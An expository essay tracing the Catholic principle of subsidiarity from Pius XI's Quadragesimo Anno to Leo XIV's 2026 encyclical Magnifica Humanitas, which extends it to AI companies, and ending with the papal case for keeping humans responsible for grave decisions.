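# Subsidiarity and human control over automated decisions in Catholic social teaching

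## What Pius XI meant by subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle in Catholic social teaching that larger bodies, above all the State, should help individuals and smaller bodies to act and should not take over what these can do themselves. Its classic wording comes from Pope Pius XI's 1931 letter *Quadragesimo Anno*. His successors have reworded it several times and extended it to fields he never considered; Leo XIV applied it to AI companies in May 2026. Outside the Church, most people who know the word know it from the European Union. *Subsidiarity in Christian Social Teaching*, in the magazine Hungarian Conservative, summarizes the EU rule as making decisions at a higher level where necessary and at a lower one wherever possible. The Catholic principle is older than that rule and applies to much more than levels of government.

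Catholic social teaching is the body of papal and other official Church documents on society, the economy and politics. It is usually dated from *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican (2006) summarized this teaching in a handbook, the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, built around four principles. Human dignity is the foundation. The common good means the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment more fully and easily, and solidarity means shared responsibility for one another's good. The fourth principle is subsidiarity. The Vatican warns against using any of the principles without the others, and subsidiarity is the one people most often use alone.

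### How much weight a document carries

These documents do not all bind Catholics equally. *Quadragesimo Anno* is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope. An encyclical has more authority than a note, in which a Vatican department explains or applies teaching, or a speech, which a pope gives to one audience on one occasion. The Vatican's Compendium puts the teaching of popes and councils first, but it also makes the weight of a teaching depend on its nature, how independent it is of passing circumstances, and how often the Church has invoked it. A speech that repeats what several encyclicals contain therefore has much more authority than one that introduces a new idea.

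The same criteria apply within a single encyclical, where a general principle carries more weight than a scheme for reorganising industry in the 1930s. Pius XI made a similar distinction when he claimed supreme authority over the moral side of economic life but none over "matters of technique". The encyclical's drafter, Oswald von Nell-Breuning, did not think it infallible. In *The Drafting of Quadragesimo Anno* (1985), he recalled that Jesuits of his generation knew infallibility did not cover such a text but still trusted the Holy Spirit to keep errors out of it, a trust he found alarming forty years later.

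### Only individuals and the State

Pius XI wrote for the fortieth anniversary of Leo XIII's letter, at a time when, he said, prolonged unemployment had ruined the prosperity of nations. He leads into the principle of subsidiarity in paragraph 78 by arguing that "individualism" had overthrown and nearly extinguished the many kinds of associations that once carried a large part of social life, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State". Earlier in his own letter he gives part of the history behind this, recalling that in Leo's day governments steeped in liberalism had openly opposed workers' associations while favouring similar organisations for other classes. The usual Catholic term for a group between the individual and the State, such as a family, union, school, parish or professional association, is an intermediate body.

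Pius XI argues that the destruction of associations also harmed the State, which inherited their burdens and was "overwhelmed and crushed by almost infinite tasks and duties". He is complaining here that the State had become too busy to do its job, rather than too strong.

### Paragraphs 79 and 80

Pius XI begins his statement of the principle by conceding that conditions change, as history shows, and that many things small associations used to do "cannot be done now save by large associations". He therefore does not set a permanent list of tasks for each level. A medieval guild, for example, could look after its sick members but could not run a modern hospital, and nobody wrongs the guild by building one on a larger scale.

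Pius XI then prohibits two kinds of transfer. He calls it "gravely wrong" to transfer to the community what individuals can achieve by their own effort and enterprise. He likewise calls it an injustice, a grave evil and a disturbance of right order to give a "greater and higher association" what smaller ones can do. By "higher association" he means a larger body, such as the State, that stands above smaller ones. Because the transfer is an injustice, a ministry that takes over the work of a capable association wrongs it, even if the results are good.

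Pius XI's test is what the smaller body *can* do. On the plain wording, this is a sufficiency test, under which the smaller body keeps a function it performs adequately, even if a larger one would perform it better. The legal philosopher John Finnis supports that reading in *Subsidiarity's Roots and History* (2016). He treats the principle as a strong presumption rather than an absolute rule, and finds its deepest reason in the good of self-direction, including the self-direction of people who cooperate with one another. He holds that this good deserves respect even at some loss of efficiency. The meaning of "can" is less clear at the margin, because a body that does a thing badly can still, in some sense, do it, and Pius XI sets no threshold.

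Pius XI's reason is that every social activity ought by its nature to help the members of the social body and "never destroy and absorb them". A government destroys a union, for example, by banning it, and absorbs it by keeping its name and offices but turning it into a branch of the labour ministry. The principle takes its name from *subsidium*, the Latin for help, not from any idea that small bodies are subsidiaries of large ones. In Roman military usage, according to Hungarian Conservative, the *subsidium* was a unit behind the fighting line that supported it when needed. The theologian Joseph Komonchak, cited in Moreland's *The Pre-History of Subsidiarity* (2017), divides the principle into a negative duty not to deprive smaller bodies of their functions and a positive duty to enable them.

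In paragraph 80 Pius XI argues that subsidiarity benefits the State itself. The State should leave less important matters, which would otherwise scatter its efforts, to subordinate groups. It will then do "more freely, powerfully, and effectively" the tasks that belong to it because only it can do them: "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He concludes that the better a society keeps this graduated order, the stronger its public authority will be.

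This argument from efficiency differs from the argument from justice in paragraph 79. A State that merely wants to save its strength has a reason to hand off small matters, but not to leave the upbringing of children to families, since that is hardly a small matter. The argument from justice covers that case too. Where the two arguments differ, justice has to take priority, because Pius XI says in paragraph 79 that the principle "cannot be set aside or changed".

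For example, teachers can work out how to teach a particular class of eight-year-olds to read because they know the children. If the education ministry scripts every lesson, it takes over work the school can do, and on the sufficiency reading this is wrong even if the scripts are good. But the school cannot train its own teachers, set a fair national examination, or pay for a speech therapist whom only six pupils need, so the ministry owes it help with these. The ministry may also inspect the school, which is "watching", and stop a head who steals from the budget, which is "restraining". The school has roughly the same duties to parents as the ministry has to the school, so it should help them bring up their children without replacing them.

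Decentralisation is a poor name for subsidiarity. Suppose the ministry hands responsibility for its lesson scripts to twenty regional offices. Decisions are now made closer to the classroom, but the offices are still part of the State and the teachers have gained nothing. Pius XI wanted to restore bodies outside the State, with a life and purposes of their own. Decentralisation also moves tasks only downwards, while his opening concession allows them to move up when conditions change. And a ministry that cuts off a struggling school "to respect its independence" has decentralised, but it has failed in its duty to help.

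Subsidiarity, as Pius XI described it, also leaves room for a strong State. Fred Kammer, a Jesuit writing in Loyola University New Orleans' *Understanding CST*, says American conservatives have wrongly invoked the principle to support block grants to the states, welfare cuts and unregulated markets. He argues that larger bodies have a responsibility to act when smaller ones cannot or will not cope with a problem. The 1931 encyclical supports his reading. In it, Pius XI praises Leo XIII for teaching that government is more than a guardian of law and order, and that the poor have a special claim on its protection because the rich can defend themselves. He lets public authority define the duties of owners where the common good requires it. He even agrees with moderate socialists that the State should keep certain kinds of property for itself, because they bring a "dominating power" too great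 for private hands. Spring Hill College's *Pius XI* reports that Franklin Roosevelt called the encyclical "as radical as I am" in 1932. Roosevelt was running for president that year and had good reason to be polite about a pope, so the remark is weak evidence, though it would be an odd way to describe an argument for small government.

### Private dictatorship and the self-governing professions

Pius XI was concerned about economic power as well as the power of the State. In paragraph 88 he says that free competition is justified and useful within limits but cannot direct economic life. He thinks it has already given way to something worse, an "economic dictatorship" that needs strong curbs and "cannot curb and rule itself".

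In paragraphs 105 to 109, Pius XI describes how power over the economy had gathered in the hands of a few people, who were often not owners but trustees and managing directors of other people's invested funds. Because they controlled money, they also controlled credit, which he calls the "life-blood" of the economic system, and no one could act against their will. He blames unlimited competition, which lets only the strongest survive, often those who fight most violently and heed their conscience least. People fight first for supremacy within the economy, then for control of the State so they can use its resources in that fight, and finally States use their economic strength against one another. The State should be an impartial arbiter, but he says it has become a slave to greed. His remedy, in paragraph 110, is to bring both competition and economic dictatorship under public authority in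 the matters that belong to it.

Pius XI, however, condemns the financiers' power in the name of social justice and social charity, not as a breach of subsidiarity. When he applies the principle in paragraph 80, the higher association he has in view is the State. Kammer thinks a company can also be a "greater and higher association", and reads the principle as a warning against any overbearing social actor, including large corporations. This is a natural extension, since Pius XI speaks of "every social activity", and a bank that dictates terms to all the workshops in a district can do to them much of what a ministry could. But it goes beyond the 1931 text, and the later popes who adopt it are developing the principle.

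Pius XI's plan for restoring the associations between the individual and the state was more specific, and it has aged worse. In paragraphs 81 to 87, he argued that the labour market splits people into two armies, those who hire and those who offer themselves for hire. He wanted to rebuild what he called the Industries and Professions, self-governing bodies that would place people according to their function in society rather than their side of the labour market. Just as neighbours form towns, he argued, people in the same trade form guilds, which are natural to civil society if not essential to it. In such a guild, the interests shared by the whole trade come first, above all its contribution to the common good. Where the interests of employers and workers conflict, each side may deliberate and, if necessary, decide separately. The members choose their own form of government. People also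 remain free to found other associations with whatever rules they like, and he hoped that these would prepare the way for the guilds.

Mussolini's Italy already had a system rather like this in 1931, and Pius XI describes it in paragraphs 91 to 95. The State gave legal standing to approved syndicates of workers and of employers, and only these could conclude labour agreements. Joining was voluntary, but everyone in the trade had to pay the dues and keep to the agreements. Delegates of the two sides formed the corporations, which were organs of the State. The law forbade strikes and lock-outs. Pius XI lists the advantages as obvious ones: the classes work together peacefully, the system represses socialist organisations, and a special magistracy exercises authority. He then turns to the reservations, which concern what paragraph 79 calls absorption, and attributes them to others. There are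 "some who fear" that the State is substituting itself for free activity when it should confine itself to necessary help, that the new order is too bureaucratic and political, and that it serves particular political ends more than a better society.

It is hard to say how far the Pope shared that worry, and von Nell-Breuning's memoir explains part of the difficulty. The Pope wrote those paragraphs himself, by hand in Italian, late in the work, and sent them to be inserted. Wlodimir Ledochowski, the head of the Jesuits, who ran the project, told von Nell-Breuning that he had a duty to report any doubts. Von Nell-Breuning had none, and found a place where the note fitted smoothly. He later blamed the insertion, and himself for approving it, for the "total misunderstanding" of the encyclical as a plea for corporatism, a State-run order of trades. He took the Pope's praise for diplomatic irony.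 Mussolini evidently did not feel flattered, since he vented his anger on the Catholic youth organisations. But when Austria adopted a constitution in 1934 that supposedly put the encyclical into practice, the Pope praised it highly, and von Nell-Breuning was dismayed. He thought a "*Quadragesimo Anno* state" was a contradiction in terms, because the encyclical prescribes no form of state and aims only to relieve the State of tasks that are not its business.

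This testimony comes from an interested party speaking from memory decades later, having destroyed his papers in the 1930s to keep them from the Gestapo. The text supports him on the central point, since guilds whose members choose their own constitution differ from corporations that serve as organs of the State. Misner (2004) adds that the encyclical presupposed more democratic conditions than Italy had, and that the crisis between Church and regime after their 1929 treaty, the concordat, overshadowed it there. Still, on any reading, the author of the principle began with the advantages when he discussed a plain case of absorption by a government that had outlawed strikes.

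Bradley and Brugger (2019), in *Quadragesimo anno (1931)*, observe that by the time of John XXIII, who became pope in 1958, official teaching gave much less weight to the vocational groups and the corporatist order, while subsidiarity had become an established part of it. This is roughly what one would expect from the Compendium's criteria. Later popes dropped the guilds, which depended heavily on the circumstances of their time, but kept returning to subsidiarity, which depended on those circumstances much less.

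### Where the principle came from

The idea of subsidiarity predates Pius XI. Armstrong (2016) traces two independent lines of development, one Italian and one German. The Italian line starts with Luigi Taparelli d'Azeglio (1793–1862), a Jesuit who tried to derive a just social order from natural law. Taparelli saw society as made up of smaller societies at different levels, each with its own rights and duties, and he thought the State should recognise them, support them and help them work together. The historian Thomas Behr, in *Luigi Taparelli D'Azeglio, S.J.*, reports that people have credited Taparelli with coining the phrase "social justice". He also reports that Pius XI told students to read Taparelli right after Thomas Aquinas, although few seem to have done so.

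The German line starts with Wilhelm von Ketteler (1811–1877), bishop of Mainz, who spent his career resisting the centralising administrative state. *Evolution of the Principle of Solidarity* names Ketteler and the economist Heinrich Pesch as the first theorists of subsidiarity, and credits Pesch's follower Gustav Gundlach with turning it into an abstract principle. People who learn about subsidiarity through Ketteler see it as a defence against the State, while those who learn about it through Taparelli see it as an account of how the parts of a society, including the State, cooperate. This difference may explain some of the later quarrels.

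The idea also has older roots, some of them outside Catholicism. Hungarian Conservative points to the Calvinist Johannes Althusius, who in 1603 described society as a community of communities that share power and do not surrender it to a ruler. Finnis finds the idea in Aquinas and in two non-Catholics, John Stuart Mill and the English legal historian F. W. Maitland. In 1891, Leo XIII had most of the elements of the principle but did not formulate it. He recognized that the State has real duties to the poor, that families and individuals have a freedom of their own, and that people have a natural right to form associations.

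The formula reached the encyclical through very few people. Pius XI bypassed the Vatican offices and gave the job to Ledochowski, who passed it to von Nell-Breuning, then about forty, on condition of strict secrecy. Von Nell-Breuning met the Pope only once and could consult almost no one. But he belonged to the Königswinter group, a discussion circle of Catholic social thinkers, and he steered its meetings towards the subjects he needed without saying why. The members were later astonished to find so many of their ideas in the encyclical. Von Nell-Breuning said he soaked up Gundlach's social philosophy "like a dried-out sponge" and put it into the draft unshortened.

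He later called it frighteningly irresponsible that a consultant could set the whole direction of an official document with almost no check. He also sensibly concluded that the meaning of such a text depends on its wording, and that neither the drafter's intentions nor the Pope's can change it. Paragraph 79 supports somewhat less than either party's admirers would like, and his conclusion is another reason to keep to its clauses.

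### From John Paul II to Benedict XVI

John Paul II (1991) restated the principle in *Centesimus Annus*, against the background of the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. He wrote that a higher community should not "interfere in the internal life" of a lower one and so deprive it of its functions. It should support the lower community in case of need and help to coordinate its activity with the rest of society, always with a view to the common good. "Interfere" is broader than the "take" and "assign" of 1931, since an authority can interfere in a body's internal life without removing any of its tasks. The duty to coordinate is also more explicit. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's official summary of its faith, uses this wording rather than that of 1931.

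John Paul II criticized the excesses of the welfare state. He wrote that by intervening directly and depriving society of its responsibility, it wastes human energies and multiplies agencies governed more by bureaucratic habits than by concern for the people they serve. This is the best evidence for the small-government reading that Kammer attacks, but it is not sufficient. In the same paragraph, John Paul II gives the State a right to intervene when monopolies delay development. He also gives it a "substitute function", which allows it in exceptional circumstances to do the work of a sector that is too weak or too new to manage, provided that it withdraws as soon as possible. And he sees the individual as "suffocated between two poles", the State and the marketplace, whereas in 1931 Pius XI had described the individual as facing only the State.

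He also adds an argument that Pius XI had not used. He says that needs are best understood and met by the people who are closest to them and act as neighbours. Refugees, the elderly, the sick and drug abusers often need someone to notice what lies beneath the material problem. Unlike the claim of justice, this argument depends on who in fact understands the needs better. It gives a strong reason to leave things to the neighbours only if they do. If a distant office understands better, the case for the smaller body has to rest on the good of self-direction, as Finnis has it, or on the injustice of taking over its work.

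The Compendium describes subsidiarity in a positive sense, as economic, institutional or legal assistance to smaller social bodies, and in a negative sense, which requires the State to refrain from anything that would in practice restrict their room to live and act. It opposes the principle to centralisation, bureaucracy and certain kinds of welfare assistance. It adds that monopolies also undermine subsidiarity, so the principle explicitly applies to private power. The State may step in where civil society cannot support economic initiative by itself, or where serious injustice calls for public authority, but for no longer than is absolutely necessary. If the school in the earlier example collapses and the ministry takes it over, the ministry should work from the first day towards handing it back. Hard cases are decided by the common good, a criterion loose enough that people who agree on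 the principle can still disagree about when a takeover has lasted too long.

In *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI (2009) moved the emphasis away from limits and towards help. He calls subsidiarity first and foremost a form of assistance to the person, which works "via the autonomy of intermediate bodies". People should receive this assistance when they cannot accomplish something on their own, and it should always aim at their emancipation, because people become free and take part in society by taking on responsibility. He sees the person as "always capable of giving something to others", and on this view, help that gives the recipient no chance to give anything back is the wrong kind of help. He also applies the principle to the governance of globalisation, where he wants several layers of authority.

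According to Church Life Journal's *Charity in Truth*, earlier teaching treated subsidiarity as a matter of justice that marked the limits of each level's responsibility, while in this encyclical Benedict XVI treats it as a manifestation of charity. The change is useful because a rule about limits gives a ministry no guidance on how to help a school well. It may also have a drawback, since a body that has suffered an injustice can demand redress, but charity is much harder to demand. Benedict XVI nowhere withdraws the language of 1931, however, and it seems fairest to read him as adding to it.

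Benedict XVI also explains more sharply than any other pope why subsidiarity needs solidarity. He writes that subsidiarity "gives way to social privatism" without solidarity, and that solidarity turns into paternalist assistance that demeans recipients if subsidiarity is missing. For instance, a ministry that leaves each school to rely on what its own neighbourhood can raise respects everyone's autonomy but abandons the poor districts. If it pays for the poor schools and then dictates how they run every hour of the day, it makes the opposite mistake. Benedict's own example is foreign aid, which can lock a country into dependence whatever the donors intend. He wants local businesses, civil society and local churches to share in distributing aid alongside governments, and he thinks the main economic help poor countries need is gradual entry for their products into international markets.

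## How recent popes turned the principle on technology companies

Benedict XVI applied subsidiarity to foreign aid and the governance of globalisation. His successor, Francis, criticised the "technocratic paradigm" in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, and Leo XIV later combined this criticism of technology with subsidiarity. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo explains the paradigm as the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. A hospital would be an example if its managers judged everything by operations per day and began to see patients who need longer as a defect, but scheduling operations by computer would not be enough to make it one.

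Francis also wrote that new technologies give those with the knowledge and money to use them "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". In paragraph 196 of the same encyclical, he said that subsidiarity gives freedom to develop the abilities present at every level of society, and also demands more responsibility for the common good from those who hold more power. He added that some economic sectors now have more power than states. This came close to the step that Leo XIV took eleven years later, but Francis did not call those sectors a higher level or work out what they owe to smaller bodies.

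In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that mentions subsidiarity once, in paragraph 42. The departments argue that people should judge an AI application by its purposes, its methods and the picture of the human being that its makers build into it. Responsibility for managing this wisely, they write, "pertains to every level of society, guided by the principle of subsidiarity" and the other principles of Catholic social teaching. An engineer, a hospital board, a parent and a ministry therefore all share this responsibility, but the departments do not explain how to divide it or say which level is likely to take over from the others. In paragraph 53 they worry that the few companies with power over the main AI applications could use it for their own gain or to sway public opinion. They treat this as a problem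 of accountability and do not connect it with subsidiarity.

In the National Catholic Reporter's *Subsidiarity: Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals* (2026), Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, links the note more directly to 1931. He writes that it condemns the monopolisation of AI and harks back to Pius XI. The departments' phrase, "significant ethical concerns", is milder than a condemnation. Scheirer has stronger evidence in a 2023 book by scholars whom the department for culture and education had brought together. They hoped that subsidiarity would give marginalised people some influence over how AI develops, so that they would not just bear its burdens. The idea was therefore circulating around the Vatican before any pope adopted it.

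### A section of wall for each family

Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and organised it around two biblical building projects. At Babel, people with a single language and a single technology start a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their walls after the exile in Babylon. Nehemiah, a Jew serving the Persian king, gets permission to go home and inspects the ruins in silence. The Pope writes in paragraph 8 that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above". He calls the families together, gives each a section of wall, listens to their concerns, coordinates the work and deals with opposition. In paragraph 13 the Pope describes a similar wall for the present, with sections for scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers, legislators, popular movements and faith communities,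 and calls this "the logic of subsidiarity".

The biblical story of rebuilding Jerusalem's wall fits the side of subsidiarity that calls on higher authorities to help smaller groups. No family could have enclosed the city alone, and a single gap would have made every other family's work useless, so the city needed someone in charge of the whole wall. Several people repaired the section opposite their own house, where they presumably knew the ground and had the most reason to build well.

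The story of Nehemiah fits Pius XI's prohibition less closely. Nehemiah assigns the sections of the wall, whereas Pius XI wrote in 1931 that the work of a family or a guild belongs to it before any authority assigns it. The role of AI companies in the story is also unclear. Paragraph 13 treats entrepreneurs as builders like everyone else, but paragraph 71 places the largest companies above everyone else. Leo XIV gives no test for when a company has moved from one position to the other.

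### Paragraphs 68 to 72

Before he turns to companies, Leo XIV defines the principle in fairly traditional terms. He derives it from the human person, arguing that because everyone is called to take charge of their own life and contribute to society, institutions must respect and support that responsibility. Higher authorities should therefore protect the freedom and creativity of smaller bodies and coordinate their work without replacing them. In paragraph 69 he repeats John Paul II's limits on State intervention but denies that subsidiarity excuses the State from acting. He also warns the State against reducing families and associations to "mere facilitators", for example by leaving a parish charity with nothing to do but hand out government forms.

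Paragraph 70 introduces participation and says that decisions belong at "the closest level possible to the persons involved", so that people do not face choices others have already made.

Leo XIV takes the new step in paragraph 71, writing that in the digital world the highest level "is not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors" with de facto power over the conditions of everyday life. These companies and platforms monopolise expertise, data and decision-making authority. They set the terms of access, the rules for what people see, the ways people interact, and even their economic opportunities. He argues that subsidiarity forbids them to impose all this from above opaquely and unilaterally. In paragraph 72 he gives States and transnational institutions the job of securing fair rules and safeguards, so that a handful of companies do not dictate the outcome alone.

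Suppose that the school in the earlier example buys a reading tutor from a large AI company, a program that picks each child's next exercise. What the Pope asks for in the two paragraphs would come to something like this:

- independent checks, such as a university with no stake in the company testing whether children who use the tutor learn to read, including those who speak another language at home
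- transparency about the algorithm, so that teachers know what it measures and what it tries to maximise (this might be reading, or it might be minutes on screen)
- fair access to data, so that the school can get its pupils' records out and use them
- avenues for recourse, so that a parent whose child has spent a year on the easy books can get someone to look at the case and change it
- a voice for teachers, parents and local associations in how the school uses the program, with public rules that oblige the company to listen

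These are mostly conditions on how a company uses its power. A company could meet the first four and still decide how the children learn to read. On the sufficiency reading of Pius XI, it would still have taken over work that the school can do. In that respect, paragraph 71 is milder than the 1931 rule, although it applies more widely.

Leo XIV returns to the subject in paragraphs 95 and 96 and states the facts more carefully. He writes that companies rather than States control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power "in many cases", and paragraph 5 says that their resources surpass those of many governments. This wording allows for States that can still tell their technology companies what to do. He argues that when a few hold such power, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight, which increases the risk of dependence, exclusion, manipulation and inequality. He proposes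 judging the power of digital infrastructure and algorithms by whether it actually fosters participation and responsibility, protects vulnerable people and gives fair access to opportunities.

### Who chooses the values

Engineers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Leo XIV says in paragraph 107 that alignment is not enough, because even a more moral AI is inadequate if a few people determine its morality. He says people must also be able to discuss openly the ethical frameworks that go into the systems and hold those frameworks to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, those in charge of AI will build their own moral outlook into the systems as an "invisible infrastructure".

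This resembles the argument about the ministry's lesson scripts, which were wrong even if they were good. Suppose a company trains a chatbot that gives millions of people sound advice about money and marriage. The families, parishes and associations that used to work out such things together have still had no part in deciding what counts as sound. The Pope also has a more ordinary worry, that a small group's values may be partial or mistaken and that outsiders will not notice, because the values are built into a product rather than written in a law that anyone can read. If the company published its values and revised them whenever critics found a fault, that would remove much of the reason for this second worry but little of the reason for the first.

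Someone has to decide how a system will behave when it goes on sale, but communities disagree about money and marriage. In paragraph 107, Leo XIV calls for shared standards, and in paragraph 109 he calls for communities to make choices. He does not explain what should happen when a community's choice conflicts with the shared standard. In practice, he asks for a more active politics, capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

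In paragraph 108, Leo XIV argues that AI tends to amplify the power of those who already have money, expertise and data. He says its oversight must therefore rest on participation and subsidiarity, especially where public goods and fundamental rights are at stake, and communities must not become passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere. He wants people to find ways to manage data as a common or shared good, since many contribute to producing it, and says John Paul II suggested something similar about collective goods. In paragraph 109, he writes that under subsidiarity communities must remain able "to make choices and corrections". It is not enough for them to supervise a system once others have fixed its standards.

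Paragraph 109 requires more than the list in paragraph 71. Independent checks and recourse are forms of oversight, and a company could provide plenty of both and still set every standard itself. Under paragraph 109, the teachers would also need a say in the standard the reading tutor uses to assess reading, and some power to change it when it doesn't suit their pupils.

The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro's lecture *Magnifica e ferita* (2026) suggests one reason why later correction matters so much. Spadaro takes up the Pope's remark that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and observes that looking after something cultivated differs from certifying a product. If developers cannot foresee everything a system will do, one inspection before sale settles little. It is less clear that communities could make the corrections themselves, since a teacher can see that a child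 is bored, but hardly any school could retrain the model.

### "Can do" and "closest possible"

Pius XI forbade larger bodies to take over what smaller ones can do. Leo XIV restates this rule in paragraph 31, in his history of Catholic social teaching. But his own definition in paragraph 68 omits the word "can", and the rule in paragraph 70 is about distance from the people involved.

A company could easily bring decisions closer to the classroom by opening an office in every country, with staff who adjust the reading tutor to the national curriculum. But the teachers would gain nothing, as with the ministry's twenty regional offices. This would not count as subsidiarity, because the Pope also demands that people take part in the decision.

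The newer wording, though, has the large advantage of covering things that smaller bodies never did. A local newspaper editor once chose what a town read about, and a branch manager decided who got a loan. If they did these jobs adequately, the rule of 1931 protects them. But no parish or trade union ever ranked billions of web pages or trained a language model, so a company that does these things has taken nothing from them, and the old prohibition hardly applies. Under the new wording, the people whom a search engine affects have a claim to be involved in decisions about it, whether or not they could run one. The new wording is vague, however. "Possible" sets no clearer threshold than "can" did, and when one setting affects a billion people, it is hard to say who is close to the decision.

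The phrase also resembles the version of subsidiarity best known outside the Church. Spadaro traces the principle from Pius XI into European law through the Maastricht Treaty and then, in 2001, into article 118 of the Italian constitution. Some of this civil history may have influenced papal language in turn. Scheirer, in the National Catholic Reporter, defines subsidiarity as letting the people most affected make the decisions whenever possible. This definition is easy to remember, but it leaves out the families, unions and associations that Pius XI most wanted to restore, so a company could meet it by giving every user a page of personal settings.

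### Whether a company can be the higher level

Even a writer for the Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, repeats paragraph 71's claim without objection and says that for the first time in centuries states are not the highest-level entities. Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026) notes more cautiously that earlier documents "almost always" put governing authorities at the top, where Leo XIV now puts AI companies, their owners, developers and financiers. The New Digest's *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* (2026) gives a practical reason to welcome the change, which is that the private systems that now run much of daily life may escape constitutional law if it restrains only the State.

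"For the first time in centuries" is too strong, because Pius XI had already described financiers fighting for control of the State, his general wording could include a company, and the Compendium applies the principle to monopolies. *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Martens Centre, the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, adds that Christian democrats must always resist excessive concentration in both the market and the State.

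The Martens Centre's best argument is that digital platforms deal with each individual directly, by algorithm, and so bypass intermediate bodies such as families, schools, churches, associations and local media, where people learn to judge and to take part. This is very close to Pius XI's complaint that only individuals and the State were left, with the platform in the State's place. John Paul II had described people as suffocating between the State and the marketplace. At the Vatican's launch of the encyclical, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) added algorithms to these two, saying that people are more than "cogs of the state, market agents, or user-tools of an algorithmic order".

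Some of the evidence for continuity is weaker than it looks. The lines about "economic dictatorship" that Scheirer quotes in the National Catholic Reporter come from passages where Pius XI appealed to social justice and did not mention subsidiarity. Leo XIV does not cite *Quadragesimo Anno* in any of his five paragraphs on the principle. For paragraphs 71 and 72 he cites only passages about popular movements and the limits of markets from *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity. Paragraph 196 of *Laudato Si'* would have been a better source. He does openly claim to be developing the tradition, since he writes in his own paragraph 17 that AI challenges the categories of social teaching from within.

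The main critic of the extension is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) objects that subsidiarity has served to limit the power of the State, not of private firms, and that "big is bad" does not seem to be a Catholic teaching. It argues that some concentration is useful because cloud computing has economies of scale and chip makers have to recover large research costs. It also expects Amazon and AMD to compete with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

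ITIF is right about where popes usually put the emphasis, but the Compendium's sentence on monopolies shows that the principle was never only about the State. Pius XI would have agreed with ITIF about size, since he conceded that many things now need large associations. But in paragraph 71 Leo XIV objects to opaque and one-sided decisions, which a small company can also make. The argument from economies of scale also has limited force, since on Finnis's reading the principle accepts some loss of efficiency for the sake of self-direction.

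The point about competition matters more, since people can leave a supplier much more easily than they can leave a State. If the school can replace its reading tutor with another next September, the company resembles a textbook publisher more than a ministry. But an applicant whom a bank turns down because of a credit score was never the scoring company's customer and has no contract to cancel. Spadaro makes the broader claim that AI has become an environment, which people are inside whether or not they want to be, unlike a tool they can put down. That seems right for credit scoring and much less so for a reading tutor. Whether a company counts as a higher level should therefore depend on how hard it is to avoid, a distinction paragraph 71 does not make.

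Calling AI companies the highest level could also grant them an authority they lack, even if every one of them were a monopoly. In Catholic teaching, a higher body has more than strength. The State has charge of the common good, and Leo XIV says in paragraph 63 that it must harmonise particular interests with the requirements of justice. This charge allows it to coordinate smaller bodies and stand in for them temporarily when they fail. A company has no such charge. If it really were the highest level, it would seem to have the right to coordinate the schools and take over a failing one, which no pope has suggested.

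Leo XIV calls the companies' power "de facto", which describes what they can do but leaves open whether they have any right to do it. In paragraph 110 he rejects the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". In paragraph 72 he has States and transnational institutions make the rules, which would be odd if the companies were the highest legitimate authority. The most reasonable reading is that a company strong enough to absorb smaller bodies has the duties of a higher association without its rights.

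On that reading, subsidiarity's duty not to absorb smaller bodies applies to companies unchanged, but its duty to help them is harder to apply. Benedict XVI wanted such help to aim at emancipation, and a company that helps a school will often make the school more dependent on its products.

Leo XIV would have been safer writing "higher" than "highest". Pius XI's levels are relative, so a software firm can be a smaller body in relation to the State, which must respect the firm's initiative, and a higher one in relation to the schools that depend on the firm. "Higher" would have been enough for Leo XIV's argument, without suggesting that States now rank below technology companies. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, would still object, because it accepts subsidiarity as the answer to concentrated power but denies that more state intervention is part of that answer.

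The encyclical has more authority than the 2025 note, and the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* calls the move from the note to the encyclical a leap. But by the Compendium's criteria, the encyclical's claims do not all carry the same weight. Popes have often taught that smaller bodies deserve protection from stronger ones, and that teaching depends little on circumstances. The claim that technology companies now stand above States is a judgement about the 2020s, and Leo XIV warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date. A later pope could drop that claim, as earlier popes dropped the guilds, and keep the rest.

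## The papal case for keeping people responsible for grave decisions

Rules that stopped AI companies from taking over the work of schools and parishes would not settle whether a machine may decide who gets a loan, who stays in prison or whom an army kills. For decisions like these, recent popes make a separate demand, which is that people must remain responsible for them. The argument has three steps:

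1. Only persons are moral agents.
2. A grave decision about someone needs an agent who can judge the case, show mercy and answer for the result.
3. So nobody may leave such a decision to a machine.

Vatican texts from 2023 to 2026 contain every part of the case for keeping people responsible for grave decisions, though no pope has set it out in quite this form. Paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note on AI from the Vatican's departments, defines a moral agent as someone who exercises freedom in making decisions and accepts their consequences. It says that, between a machine and a human being, only the human fits this definition, and only the human can follow the voice of conscience and work out prudently what good is possible in a given situation. In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV likewise writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, because they make no judgment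 of good and evil, do not grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation and cannot answer for what follows from it.

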